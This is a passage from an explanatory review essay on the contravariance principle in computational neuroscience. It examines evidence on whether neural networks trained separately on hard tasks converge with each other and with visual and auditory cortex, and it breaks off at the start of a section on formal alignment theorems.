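Matching performance is even weaker evidence. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that very similar representations almost always supported similar performance, but that high functional similarity was also common between dissimilar representations. Two systems that do equally well on a task may therefore work differently, so the contravariance principle needs the extra premise that the task is hard.

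### Do these networks explain vision or only predict it?

Even if networks and cortex really do share a good deal, one could still doubt that a network explains how vision works. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that the models that predict neurons most accurately do less to help us understand the brain. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt: scientists understand a theory if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation.

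One of her examples is an early method for reading intended arm movements from motor cortex. It assumed that each neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve as the direction of movement changes, and that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers now think both assumptions are wrong, but the method stayed in use for nearly three decades. It is also easy to understand, while later methods have tended to be harder. A deep network is an extreme case, because its builders know every weight but often cannot tell how it reaches an answer.

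Cao and Yamins take the favourable view, arguing that we can understand a network through the task, architecture and learning rule that produced it, even if we cannot follow every weight. Colaço and colleagues suggest that much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what an explanation is. Someone who requires an accurate account of the causes inside the visual system will object to every mismatch between network and brain, but someone who wants a simplified model that improves our understanding can tolerate many mismatches, such as a layer with the wrong number of units, provided that the model is right about the features it claims to share with the brain.

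The contravariance principle could partly meet Chirimuuta's demand. If it is true, we can say without any calculation that a harder task should make the systems that solve it more alike, which is the kind of rough consequence de Regt has in mind. But we couldn't use it to predict how a particular neuron will respond to a particular image. And the explanation works only if the difficulty of the task caused the resemblance, so Cao and Yamins can't use the explanation as evidence for the principle.

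### Controls that would tell the explanations apart

Predicting the network from IT, as well as IT from the network, would show whether rich features explain the match. In the example with 100 features, networks A and B both predict 60% of IT, but IT predicts only 10% of network A and 50% of network B. The score for A is low because IT carries only six of A's 60 features. A network with many irrelevant features would therefore be unlikely to score high in both directions. Sparse regression, which is better at separating trained networks from random ones, would test whether the two systems also carry the shared information in similar units.

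A good mapping should predict the target brain area accurately and still distinguish it from other areas, as Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024) propose in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*. If a layer predicts V4 and IT equally well under some mapping, its score for IT is weak evidence that the layer does what IT does.

Researchers can check the measure by using a network in place of the brain. They would record the network's simulated responses, add realistic noise, and see whether the comparison picks out that network from a group of candidates. This check is needed because, as *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns, the model that fits best under a flexible evaluation may not be the right one. If a measure fails the check, its rankings of models against real neurons deserve little trust.

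It would also help to compare only the features that the systems use. In a blog post, van Bree describes an ideal version of this test, which would train many networks on the same task, find every dimension of activity that causally affects their performance, and measure how far the networks share those dimensions with one another and with the brain. This would address Cao and Yamins's reply about metamers, because it would exclude differences that don't affect the task. The test is much easier to run in networks than in animals, since an experimenter can remove a dimension from a network and see how its performance changes.

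None of these controls shows that difficulty is the cause. To test that, researchers would need to keep the architecture and images fixed, make the task harder, and compare networks with the same effective dimensionality. If the contravariance principle is right, the networks trained on the harder task should still be more alike. That difference should disappear if harder tasks improve the match only by making features richer.

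## What happens when the difficulty of the task is varied on purpose?

When researchers make a task harder and train a new group of networks on it, the activity inside the networks tends to become more alike, even though their weights become less alike. These experiments come closest to a direct test of the contravariance principle. Most use small networks and artificial tasks so that researchers can train hundreds of networks and change one thing at a time.

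Many of the networks are recurrent. At each time step, a layer combines its new input with its own previous activity. If h(t) is the list of the units' activities at step t and x(t) is the input, then

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

where W and U hold the weights, b holds the constants, and tanh squeezes each total into the range from −1 to 1. Because activity carries over from one step to the next, the network can remember an input or produce a rhythm.

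### One task, several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, showed that a simple task can have several kinds of solution. Their smallest network had two neurons and four weights. The neurons started at 1 and 0 and had to swap values by a set time. The researchers trained 10,000 of these networks from random starting weights. Some networks moved close to the target and stayed there. Some moved in a loop that passed the target at the right moment, and others passed through it once and then faded to zero.

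They then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse, and must produce a "Go" pulse after a delay equal to the gap between them. One network timed the gap and the delay with separate patterns of activity, while another used the same pattern for both. In the second network, the Ready pulse started a countdown from the longest gap in the training data, and the Set pulse moved the countdown back to an earlier point. Both networks did the task well, but when the Set pulse came much later than it ever had in training, the second network produced its Go pulse before the Set pulse arrived.

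Turner and colleagues found only a handful of solution types for each task. They wrote that a complex task could allow more algorithms or force networks towards a single one, and that they could not predict which. Earlier work with thousands of recurrent networks had found that the underlying computation was largely the same across networks. Turner and colleagues attributed the disagreement to their choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs, which exposed differences that the training inputs did not.

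### 3,400 recurrent networks

In a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Huang, Singh and colleagues at the Kempner Institute systematically varied task difficulty. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 for each condition, and measured their degeneracy, which is how much networks vary when trained separately on the same task to the same performance. Within a condition, the networks differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. Most experiments used networks with 128 units.

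One of the four tasks is the flip-flop, a simple memory test. At each step, an input channel delivers +1, −1 or 0, and the matching output must show the most recent nonzero value. If the inputs are +1, 0, 0, −1, 0, the outputs should be +1, +1, +1, −1, −1. A network with three channels has to remember one of eight combinations, and it develops a stable state of activity for each. In the other tasks, the networks had to indicate which of two pulses was larger after a delay, produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, or track a position from speed and direction.

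Huang and colleagues stopped training shortly after a network's error fell below a threshold for its task. This matters because networks that had learned a task to different standards might differ for that reason alone. They then compared the networks in three ways:

- **Behaviour.** They ran each network on trials twice as long as those in training, or with delays twice as long, and measured how much the size of the error varied across the 50 networks. Two networks with equally large errors count as alike on this measure even if they make different mistakes.
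- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next state of its activity from recent states. They rotated one network's rule to match another's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. When they compared two samples of activity from a single network, the distance was about ten times smaller than between networks.
- **Weights.** They reordered the units of one network so that its recurrent weights matched the other's as closely as possible, then measured what difference was left.

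They also made the tasks harder in three ways. They added channels, so that a network had to do several copies of the task at once or track a position in three dimensions instead of two. In the pulse comparison task, they either lengthened the delay or required a second output that gave the size of the difference between the pulses.

Adding channels or a second output closely fits Cao and Yamins's definition of a harder task. A network that handles three channels can also handle two if we ignore the third, and the number of units stays the same. A longer delay fits the definition only if the network must still handle the shorter ones.

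All three changes made the networks' dynamics and their behaviour on longer trials more alike, but made their weights less alike. Adding channels had these effects in all four tasks. The results for dynamics and weights also held when Huang and colleagues trained networks to predict a chaotic system, and in a preliminary test with gated networks, which can learn when to keep or overwrite stored information.

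The second output led the networks to develop additional line attractors, which are rows of stable states that can hold a continuous quantity, such as the size of a difference. This may help explain why the dynamics converge. A network that only has to report which pulse was larger can do without some of this structure, so the extra demand fixes something that could otherwise vary, which is how Cao and Yamins expect difficulty to work.

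### Similar activity from different weights

Two networks can have different weights but the same dynamics because the same process can be spread across the units in many ways. Suppose two linear networks have two units each and no input. In network A, the first unit keeps its value and the second resets to 0 at every step. In network B, each unit takes the average of the two units' previous values.

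| | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | What the network remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | The value of unit 1 |
| Network B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | The average of the two units |

Each network stores one quantity and discards everything else. Rotating B's activity by 45 degrees makes it behave exactly like A's, so the distance between their dynamics is 0. But no reordering of the units makes the weights match. The difference between the two weight tables, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 1, which is as large as either table on its own.

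A harder task requires a network to build more structure of this kind, and each network can spread that structure across its units differently. The networks therefore become more alike in what they do, while the connections between their units can differ in more ways. Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on harder tasks ended up further from their starting weights, which fits this explanation. They also suggest that the good solutions to a harder task lie further apart in the space of possible weights.

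Part of the divergence could come from the distance measure. Doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them, even though the pattern of connections within each network stays the same. If harder tasks lead to larger weights, the distance will tend to grow for that reason too.

Cao and Yamins define dispersion in terms of parameter settings, so if their definition is taken literally, the result for weights counts against the principle. Huang and colleagues present their study as a confirmation because they look for the principle's effect in dynamics and behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why networks resemble brains, since researchers don't compare a network's weights with a monkey's synapses. But anyone stating the principle then has to specify which kind of similarity it predicts.

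Huang and colleagues also compared the networks with SVCCA, which reduces each network's activity to its main directions and then finds the weighted sums of activity in the two networks that correlate most strongly. On this measure, harder tasks did not consistently make the networks more alike.

Huang and colleagues did not expect the two measures to agree. SVCCA treats each moment as a separate sample, so shuffling the moments in the same way for both networks would not change the score. It therefore does not capture how one state leads to the next, which is how a recurrent network computes. Huang and colleagues are probably right that dynamics are better to compare in these networks. But neural predictivity, RSA and CKA are also static measures, and nearly all the evidence from vision depends on them.

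### How the networks learn, and how large they are

A network can learn a task in two ways. In "lazy" learning, it keeps most of the random features it started with and makes small adjustments to use them. In feature learning, it reshapes its internal activity to suit the task. Huang and colleagues controlled the balance between the two with a single number that scales the network's output and its learning rate.

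With stronger feature learning, as with harder tasks, the networks' dynamics on familiar inputs became more alike and their weights less alike. But their behaviour on trials longer than those used in training became less alike, and in three of the four tasks their average error on these longer trials also rose. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks had fitted the training trials too closely.

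| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network, feature learning held fixed | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty on complex connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The second row is a problem for the contravariance principle's explanation of the first row. Changing the strength of feature learning doesn't change the task or the number of units, so essentially the same solutions remain possible. The networks' dynamics still became more alike, so training must have reached a different selection of those solutions. Harder tasks also led to stronger feature learning. Some of the convergence on harder tasks may therefore come from how the networks learned them, and we can't tell how much comes from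 there being fewer possible solutions.

Network size poses a similar problem. Huang and colleagues compared networks with 64, 128 and 256 units, and tested more sizes between 32 and 512 on the flip-flop task. Larger networks were more alike at all three levels. Yet a larger network has more possible solutions, because it can copy any solution of a smaller one and leave the extra units idle.

Isolating the effect of size required holding the strength of feature learning roughly constant, since larger networks tend to learn more lazily. With ordinary training the result was usually the same, but on the flip-flop task the widest networks became lazy and their dynamics became less alike. This could help explain why researchers disagree about whether size makes networks converge.

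These results fit poorly with Cao and Yamins's advice to use a network just large enough for its task, though they don't refute the principle, which compares networks of the same size. On the Kempner Institute's website, Huang and Rajan give nearly the opposite advice to researchers looking for mechanisms that networks share. They recommend larger networks, harder tasks, or penalties that favour connections that are sparse or have only a few independent patterns. For researchers who want to model differences between individuals, they suggest smaller or lazier networks.

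### Different tasks, the same cities

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, all the networks in a group learned the same task. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes networks that learned different tasks about the same world. Park (2026) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*.

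The world consisted of 5,075 real cities, each with a random identification number. Small six-layer transformers learned to answer questions about them. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and the compass direction from one to another. The networks received only the identification numbers and the answers, so they had to infer where the cities were.

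Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Training on distance produced threads of cities, training on angle produced a curved sheet, and training on compass direction produced separate clusters. Park then used CKA to compare the city representations of networks that had no task in common. Networks trained on two tasks each were much more alike than networks trained on one. The average CKA in the last three layers levelled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks, while representations in the layer before them continued to converge.

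This is the reverse of the XOR example, where two networks with different extra tasks were certain to differ. The likely reason is that a network can answer all seven of Park's questions from the cities' coordinates. When two networks need the same information, adding tasks can push them towards the same map, even if the tasks are different.

Park sees the result as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. There are at least two other possible explanations. Every network trained on 42 million examples, but with a million distinct examples per task, so the networks with more tasks also saw more varied data. The workshop paper reports that even the networks trained on one task contained a linear map of the cities, and that training on several tasks made this map larger relative to the rest of the activity.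 Since CKA gives more weight to directions in which the activity varies more, the score could rise because a feature the networks already shared had grown, even if the extra tasks ruled out no solutions.

The networks could not learn one of the seven tasks, deciding whether two line segments cross, when trained on it alone, but they learned it when Park paired it with any other task. Training succeeded more easily here even though the network had more to do, so the number of networks that could solve a task is evidently a poor guide to how easily training will find one.

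Park also tested whether a network trained on all seven tasks could add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to its map. Further training on some tasks placed the new cities correctly. When the training included distances, the errors in their positions were nearly ten times larger, apparently because the network had stored the new cities separately from the shared map. Two networks with matching maps might therefore still respond differently to new information.

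Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, found much weaker agreement with tasks about permutations, which are reorderings of a list of numbers. A network might have to count how often a number is followed by a smaller one. Networks that were each trained on a single property had an average CKA of 0.14 with each other if their properties were mathematically related and 0.09 otherwise.

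With four properties per network, the averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.36. These are higher than the averages for single properties, as the principle would suggest, but far below Park's 0.85. The scores also did not rise consistently as Meng and colleagues increased the number of related properties between two networks. Park's networks needed only two coordinates for each city, but a permutation of 30 numbers has no such short description, so there may be no compact representation for Meng's networks to converge on.

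The permutation experiment is a less controlled test of difficulty than Huang and colleagues' because its networks trained for a fixed number of steps instead of until they reached a fixed level of performance. Networks with more tasks therefore practiced each one less. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tasks affected how well the networks learned them. This matters because the contravariance principle concerns only networks that succeed at their tasks.

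### A test with brain data

In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on hearing tasks with the human brain, which none of the experiments above did. They could change the task without changing the sounds because each training clip had three labels: a spoken word, the speaker, and the background sound. They trained two architectures to identify either one of these or all three at once. They then compared the networks with fMRI responses in the auditory cortex of 28 people, from two separate experiments that used the same 165 natural sounds.

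A network trained on all three tasks matched the cortical responses best overall, on both regression and RSA, as we'd expect if a more demanding combination of tasks brings networks closer to the brain. But when Tuckute and colleagues separated the responses into components, the results suggested a different explanation. Networks trained to recognise words or speakers best predicted the component selective for speech, while networks trained to recognise background sounds best predicted those selective for music and pitch. The networks trained on all three tasks predicted each component about as well as the best single-task network.

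The combined networks seem to have acquired the features that each task required, and different features matched different parts of cortex. If the combined task had narrowed the networks towards a single brain-like solution, we might have expected a closer match within the components as well. A defender of the principle could still say that each task ruled out networks without the relevant features. Either way, which parts of cortex the networks matched depended on the particular tasks and couldn't have been predicted from the number of tasks alone.

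Tuckute and colleagues also varied difficulty by training networks to recognise words or speakers either in background noise or in quiet. The networks trained in noise predicted brain responses better for both tasks, with both architectures and in both sets of recordings. They even predicted the music component better. But noise changes the sounds a network is trained on as well as making recognition harder, and the background clips included music. The improvement could therefore come partly from the wider range of sounds. Similarly, networks trained on handwritten digits may have matched cortex poorly because digits look so little like natural scenes.

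This experiment provides one of the checks needed to separate the effect of difficulty from that of rich features. Across all the models, including nine built by others, effective dimensionality accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how well a layer predicted the brain. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that dimensionality matters a little but cannot explain most of the differences. They did not compare single-task and combined networks of equal dimensionality, which would have been a stronger check.

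### How far this bears on vision

Of these experiments, the audio study is the most similar to the work on visual cortex, because it used natural inputs, large feedforward networks and the usual comparisons with brain data. It tested whether networks trained on more tasks were more similar to the brain, but not whether they were more similar to one another. Huang and colleagues compared the networks with one another but had no brain data. Support for the contravariance principle requires both results from the same networks, because the principle says that networks trained on hard tasks resemble the brain because those tasks have few solutions.

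The results for recurrent networks are harder to apply to vision. A feedforward network processes a photograph in a single pass and has no activity unfolding over time, so the measure on which Huang and colleagues found convergence does not apply to it in the same way. They suggest that SVCCA may be more useful for such networks, but harder tasks had no consistent effect on that measure. Visual cortex has recurrent connections, so the results might apply more directly to recurrent models of it, such as CORnet-S.

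The artificial tasks are also easy compared with vision. Even a flip-flop with several channels has a short, exact description, and an experimenter can list the states a network needs to solve it. Nobody can write such a list for object recognition, where a network may succeed by using texture, background or watermarks. Making the task harder can remove one of these shortcuts or make a new one useful. In Park's experiment, most of the convergence came with the second task, and the third added little in the later layers. If vision works in a similar way, moderately accurate networks may already have most of the similarity that a harder version of the same task could produce.

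## Do vision networks trained separately on the same task end up alike?

Two vision networks that differ only in their random starting weights usually end up with similar early layers and less similar later ones. Networks with different architectures or training objectives also share some features, and these match the brain best. The contravariance principle applies to pairs of networks as well as to a network and a brain. Pairs of networks are easier to compare because researchers can record every unit's response to as many images as they like.

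### The same design from a new random start

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks classified images about equally well, but their intermediate and higher layers represented the images quite differently. Mehrer and colleagues traced the differences to how the networks arranged images within a category. A network has to separate cats from dogs, but training apparently does little to determine which cats it represents as similar to each other.

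This is a problem when comparing a single trained network with IT, because some of its score may be due to that particular copy rather than the design.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found more agreement. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on ImageNet, using two sizes of ResNet and two of VGG, an older design, and compared each layer with the same layer in the other copy. They mapped one copy to the other in three ways: linear regression; Procrustes, which allows only rotation and reflection; and permutation, the strictest, which pairs each unit with a single unit in the other copy. They scored each mapping by the correlation between the matched responses.

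Agreement between the two copies was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth on all three measures, though deeper layers still scored above 0.5 on the more forgiving ones. The average Procrustes score for trained networks was 145% higher than for untrained ones in the first half of the layers and 494% higher in the second half. Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes, so the two copies arranged the images in much the same shape and differed mainly in its orientation.

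These results conflict less with those of Mehrer and colleagues than the descriptions suggest. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance, so researchers could reasonably call it either convergence or a substantial difference.

People's brains show a similar decline. When Kapoor and colleagues compared four people's fMRI responses to the same 1,000 images, agreement fell from V1 to the higher ventral areas. Later stages may be less constrained in brains too, or exactly corresponding regions may just be harder to find there in different people.

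### Apart after the nonlinearity, together again before the next

How similar two copies of a network look also depends on where in a layer they are compared. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, by Thobani and colleagues, compares networks both on the weighted sums of each unit's inputs, before the nonlinearity is applied, and on the units' outputs afterward.

The networks were versions of AlexNet trained without labels to tell individual images apart. They differed in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Thobani and colleagues replaced the ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that approaches zero without reaching it, and added noise to make the units behave more like neurons. They recorded the networks' responses to 10,000 photographs, fitted mappings between networks on 80% of the photographs and tested the mappings on the rest.

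Before the nonlinearity, the units' summed inputs in one network were close to a linear function of those in the other, at every layer. After the nonlinearity, a linear map between the two networks' activations fit only moderately well, especially in the middle layers. The summed inputs to the next layer were again close to linearly related. Thobani and colleagues call this repeated weakening and recovery of the linear relationship "zippering".

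Suppose two ReLU units in network A have total inputs a and b, and two in network B have total inputs a + b and a − b. The networks differ in these units, but a linear map converts either pair of totals into the other exactly.

| Image | Totals in A | A after ReLU | Totals in B | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1, −2 | 0, 0 | −3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Second | −2, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |

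After the ReLU, network A responds identically to the two images and network B does not, so no function of A's outputs can predict B's responses to both. Softplus discards no information, but it makes the relation between the networks' outputs nonlinear, so a linear map no longer fits.

Thobani and colleagues tested this explanation with a mapping that undoes the softplus in one network, applies a linear map, and applies the softplus again. It predicted the other network's outputs much better than linear regression did. A far more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, did not do substantially better. Apart from the softplus, most of the predictable relationship between the two networks was therefore linear.

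More surprisingly, the two networks agree again at the next layer. That layer's totals are weighted sums of outputs that match only moderately well, so its weights presumably pick out mostly what the networks have in common. Yamins and Nayebi offer a theorem to explain the pattern.

Zippering also matters for comparisons with the brain. A unit's output corresponds roughly to a neuron's firing rate, and its total corresponds to the combined input the neuron receives, which is much harder to record. A linear regression on firing rates may therefore make two systems look less alike than they are. In recordings from 31 mice, roughly correcting for the nonlinearity improved predictions of one animal's responses from another's. The same correction made no noticeable difference in human fMRI data, perhaps because each fMRI measurement averages over many neurons.

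This is good evidence that the random start matters little for networks of this kind. It is weaker evidence for the contravariance principle, because Thobani and colleagues had no copies trained on an easier task for comparison.

### Do single units match?

Two layers can carry the same information even if no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study, found roughly this: groups of units spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, but the individual units within a group pointed in different directions. It also found that networks learned some features reliably and others only sometimes.

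Kapoor and colleagues tested whether individual units have any special status by randomly rotating one network's activity. The rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them but preserves exactly the same information. If the original units were arbitrary, the permutation score should have stayed about the same, but it almost always fell.

| Network | Permutation score, original units (lowest to highest layer) | After random rotation |
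|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The likely reason is the ReLU, which never produces a negative output. Rotating two units by 45 degrees turns the pattern (0, 1) into about (−0.71, 0.71), which no ReLU layer can produce. The only rotations that keep every non-negative pattern non-negative are those that just reorder the units. Vision transformers are less constrained, because they use a different nonlinearity and often have none in their penultimate layer. Rotating their activations did not change the permutation score.

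Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, ask the same question about brains. Methods such as RSA and CKA ignore the tuning of individual neurons, which is harmless only if that tuning is arbitrary. According to Kapoor and colleagues, an earlier, 2024 version of this work found preferred directions both in brains and in the penultimate layers of trained networks, and found that these directions partly matched between brains and convolutional networks.

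Rich features and a flexible regression can't easily explain a match between single units. But if the match depends on the ReLU, part of it comes from the architecture, however hard the task is. The match is also far from complete. Thobani and colleagues predicted the responses of one network, mouse or person from those of another less accurately by matching individual units or neurons than by linear regression. They suggest that the right mapping lies between these two methods and mixes units only within small groups.

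### Most of the agreement comes early in training

Kapoor and colleagues followed pairs of networks over the first ten epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through all the training images). Most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch, well before the networks reached their best accuracy. If networks agree because few solutions perform well, we would expect them to continue becoming more alike as their accuracy improves. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared images, similar architectures and the early dynamics of learning drive most of the convergence, and they say this challenges the contravariance principle.

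This result seriously challenges the contravariance principle. Cao and Yamins count naming more of the same photographs correctly as a harder task, so two networks have solved a harder task after ten epochs of training than after one. The architecture was fixed, as the principle requires, but the gain in accuracy brought little more agreement between the networks.

A defender of the principle could answer that one epoch on ImageNet already involves more than a million labelled photographs, which may be enough for the task to rule out most of the alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when within the first epoch the agreement appeared, so their data can't exclude this. They also admit that their measures may miss subtle later changes. But networks trained without labels showed the same early rise, so the labels can't be essential. Agreement also rose early in small language models,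 peaking after 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then levelling off or falling slightly, while their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.

Resemblance to the brain also seems to come early in training. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that brain alignment rose before task performance did, but that the two were correlated over the whole of training, at 0.98 in one vision network.

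Kapoor and colleagues' results on unfamiliar images fit the principle better. They tested ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise. The early layers of two copies of a network still agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers agreed less. The later layers agreed most on the kinds of picture the copies could still classify. We would expect this if success at the task makes networks alike, although a badly degraded picture might produce both more errors and less consistent activity for other reasons.

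### Different architectures

Changing the architecture reduces the agreement but doesn't remove it. Kapoor and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of another and found that layers at similar depths matched best, even between a ResNet and a VGG. This held for both the strict and the lenient measures. The networks apparently go through similar stages in the same order, though all four are convolutional and so share much of their design.

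*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares networks and monkey brains by how strongly their activity favours one category over another on each image. Networks from the same family agreed much more than networks from different families. Although all the networks had trained on the same photographs, they did not seem to converge on a single solution, and they were not significantly more alike than two monkeys were. Earlier studies that compared only which images each network or person got wrong found much more agreement between networks than between people.

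Some of the agreement between architectures may come from the way it is measured. *Dogs aren’t Cars* argues that CKA mixes up agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When the test images span many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score, and any two networks that can tell dogs from cars will score well. The networks with the lowest capacity agreed most closely under CKA.

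That last result doesn't clearly support the contravariance principle. Small networks might score well because they have fewer solutions available, which would fit the principle, but also because they represent little beyond the categories.

### Different training objectives

Networks trained on different tasks can also share features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview, cites earlier findings that networks trained with labels learn similar representations to networks trained without them, and that networks trained on photographs of objects learn similar representations to networks trained on photographs of places.

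However, the agreement depends on the task. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* breaks the representations of 162 vision models into separate dimensions and measures how consistently each one reappears in other models. Dimensions from the Taskonomy models, a group trained on a range of visual tasks, reappeared much less often than usual. Within this group, models trained to identify things had more widely shared dimensions than models trained on geometry or two-dimensional image features. The Taskonomy models may differ from the rest partly because they were trained on pictures of building interiors.

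### Which features do networks share, and do those match the brain?

Two networks can get the same overall similarity score by being moderately alike everywhere or by being very alike in one part and unrelated in the rest. To distinguish these cases, Chen and Bonner scored each dimension of a network's activity separately. They used the principal components of each layer as the dimensions and tried to predict each one from the activity of other networks. The typical correlation is the dimension's universality. They then tried to predict the same dimension from the fMRI responses of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs, which gave its brain similarity.

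Because this regression runs from brain to network, any feature without a counterpart in the brain gets a low score of its own.

| What differed between the networks | Networks | Dimensions scored |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 ResNet-18s | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 designs | 149,743 |
| Training objective | 9 ResNet-50s | 43,132 |
| Starting weights, no training | 20 ResNet-18s | 9,413 |

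The results were similar across the three trained groups. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain, while the small minority that nearly all the networks shared did have counterparts there. Hardly any dimensions were both brain-like and specific to one network. We'd expect to find such dimensions if a particular architecture or objective were especially close to the brain's.

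Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because random filters respond to natural images in predictable ways. These dimensions reflected properties such as broad changes in brightness, and they matched the brain much less well than those shared by trained networks. In trained networks, the most widely shared dimensions of the late layers grouped images by meaning, into categories such as animals, food and sports.

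Removing all but the ten or so most universal dimensions of a trained network can have little effect on its RSA score, but this is less impressive given that those dimensions tend to have the most variance and RSA gives high-variance dimensions the most weight. Counting dimensions can also overstate how much of a network is unshared, since many of its thousands of components carry very little variance.

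*Characterizing Universal Object Representations* also finds that the shared dimensions predict macaque IT and people's judgements of similarity better than the others do, but that dimensions specific to one model contribute just as much to how that model arranges images. The shared dimensions mostly separate categories, while the model-specific ones vary more within a category and relate to lower-level visual properties. This fits Mehrer and colleagues' explanation for why copies of the same network differ.

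In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues developed a way to find images and sentences that different models represent alike, and others that the models represent differently, so they could compare how well the models matched the brain on each kind. They conclude that models resemble the brain because high-performing models and brains have converged on the same representations.

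This evidence supports the claim that networks that solve the same hard task are alike only in part of what they represent, chiefly in how they separate kinds of things, and that this part accounts for much of their resemblance to the brain. The rest can vary widely without much effect on performance. Cao and Yamins could accept this, because they expected similarity only in the respects that matter for the task. Universality scores can identify the shared features before anyone looks at brain data, so a defender of the principle no longer has to decide after the fact which differences to ignore.

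But a feature that many networks share isn't necessarily one that their task requires. The nine networks with different objectives in Chen and Bonner's comparison had learned tasks such as naming objects, solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting rotated images. It isn't obvious that these tasks are all equally hard, or that they require the same features. But the networks were all trained on natural photographs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that if a network's internal structure mainly reflects its data, then studying networks may really mean studying the data. Van Bree's ideal test, which counts only the dimensions that affect performance, would show whether the task needs the shared ones.

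## Can the principle be proved?

In a preprint dated August 2026, Yamins and Nayebi tried to formalize the contravariance principle. They proved that, with rare exceptions, if two networks have matching outputs and no redundant units, their hidden units match one to one. Cao and Yamins had required only that both networks succeed at the same hard task, which is a weaker condition. The theorems therefore support the principle only to the extent that networks that succeed at such a task also meet the stricter conditions.

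### Weak and strong alignment

Yamins and Nayebi compare two networks, A and B, with similar designs and the same nonlinearity (ReLU or softplus). They look at each unit's input to the nonlinearity, z = Wh + b.

Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map turns A's totals into B's. That is, there is a matrix T and a list of constants a such that z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a for every input x in the task. The map must also be injective, meaning it never sends two different patterns to the same one, so it loses no information from A's layer. Linear regression tests for an approximate version of this match.

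Two layers are strongly aligned if the map only reorders and rescales the units. Each unit in A then has a partner in B whose total is α times its own. In a ReLU network, α can be any nonzero number, but in a softplus network it must be 1. When only some units have partners, Yamins and Nayebi report the fraction of A's units that do.

Because α can be negative, two ReLU units can "match" even if they respond to different images. If α = −1, one unit is active for exactly the images on which the other is silent. An experimenter who recorded both outputs would probably not describe them as the same kind of neuron.

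### An affine map cannot remove a bend

Layers can be weakly aligned without being strongly aligned. For example, an affine map converts the totals a and b into a + b and a − b, but neither new total is a multiple of an old one. Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem rules this out for the units the task uses, as long as the networks are weakly aligned at both that layer and the next.

A ReLU unit's output is zero while its total input is negative and rises once the total is positive, so the output has a bend at zero. A unit counts as used if its total is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight, so that the bend is passed on to that layer.

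Suppose A's units have the totals a and b, and B's have a + b and a − b. If b stays at 1 while a rises from −2 to 2, the output of A's first unit bends at a = 0 and the output of its second stays at 1. B's outputs bend at a = −1 and a = 1. The next layer's totals are weighted sums of these outputs, so they bend in the same places. Stretching a bent line or adding a straight line to it cannot move the bend, so no affine map can turn A's next layer into B's.

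If the next layers do match, B's units must bend wherever A's used units do. Each unit bends where its total is zero, and two affine functions that are zero in exactly the same places are multiples of each other. So each used unit in A has a counterpart in B that differs from it only in scale.

Softplus has no sharp bend, but a similar argument works with its curvature. Yamins and Nayebi must exclude units that duplicate or mirror one another, because the curves of two mirrored units can cancel and leave a straight line.

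### Counting the units a task needs

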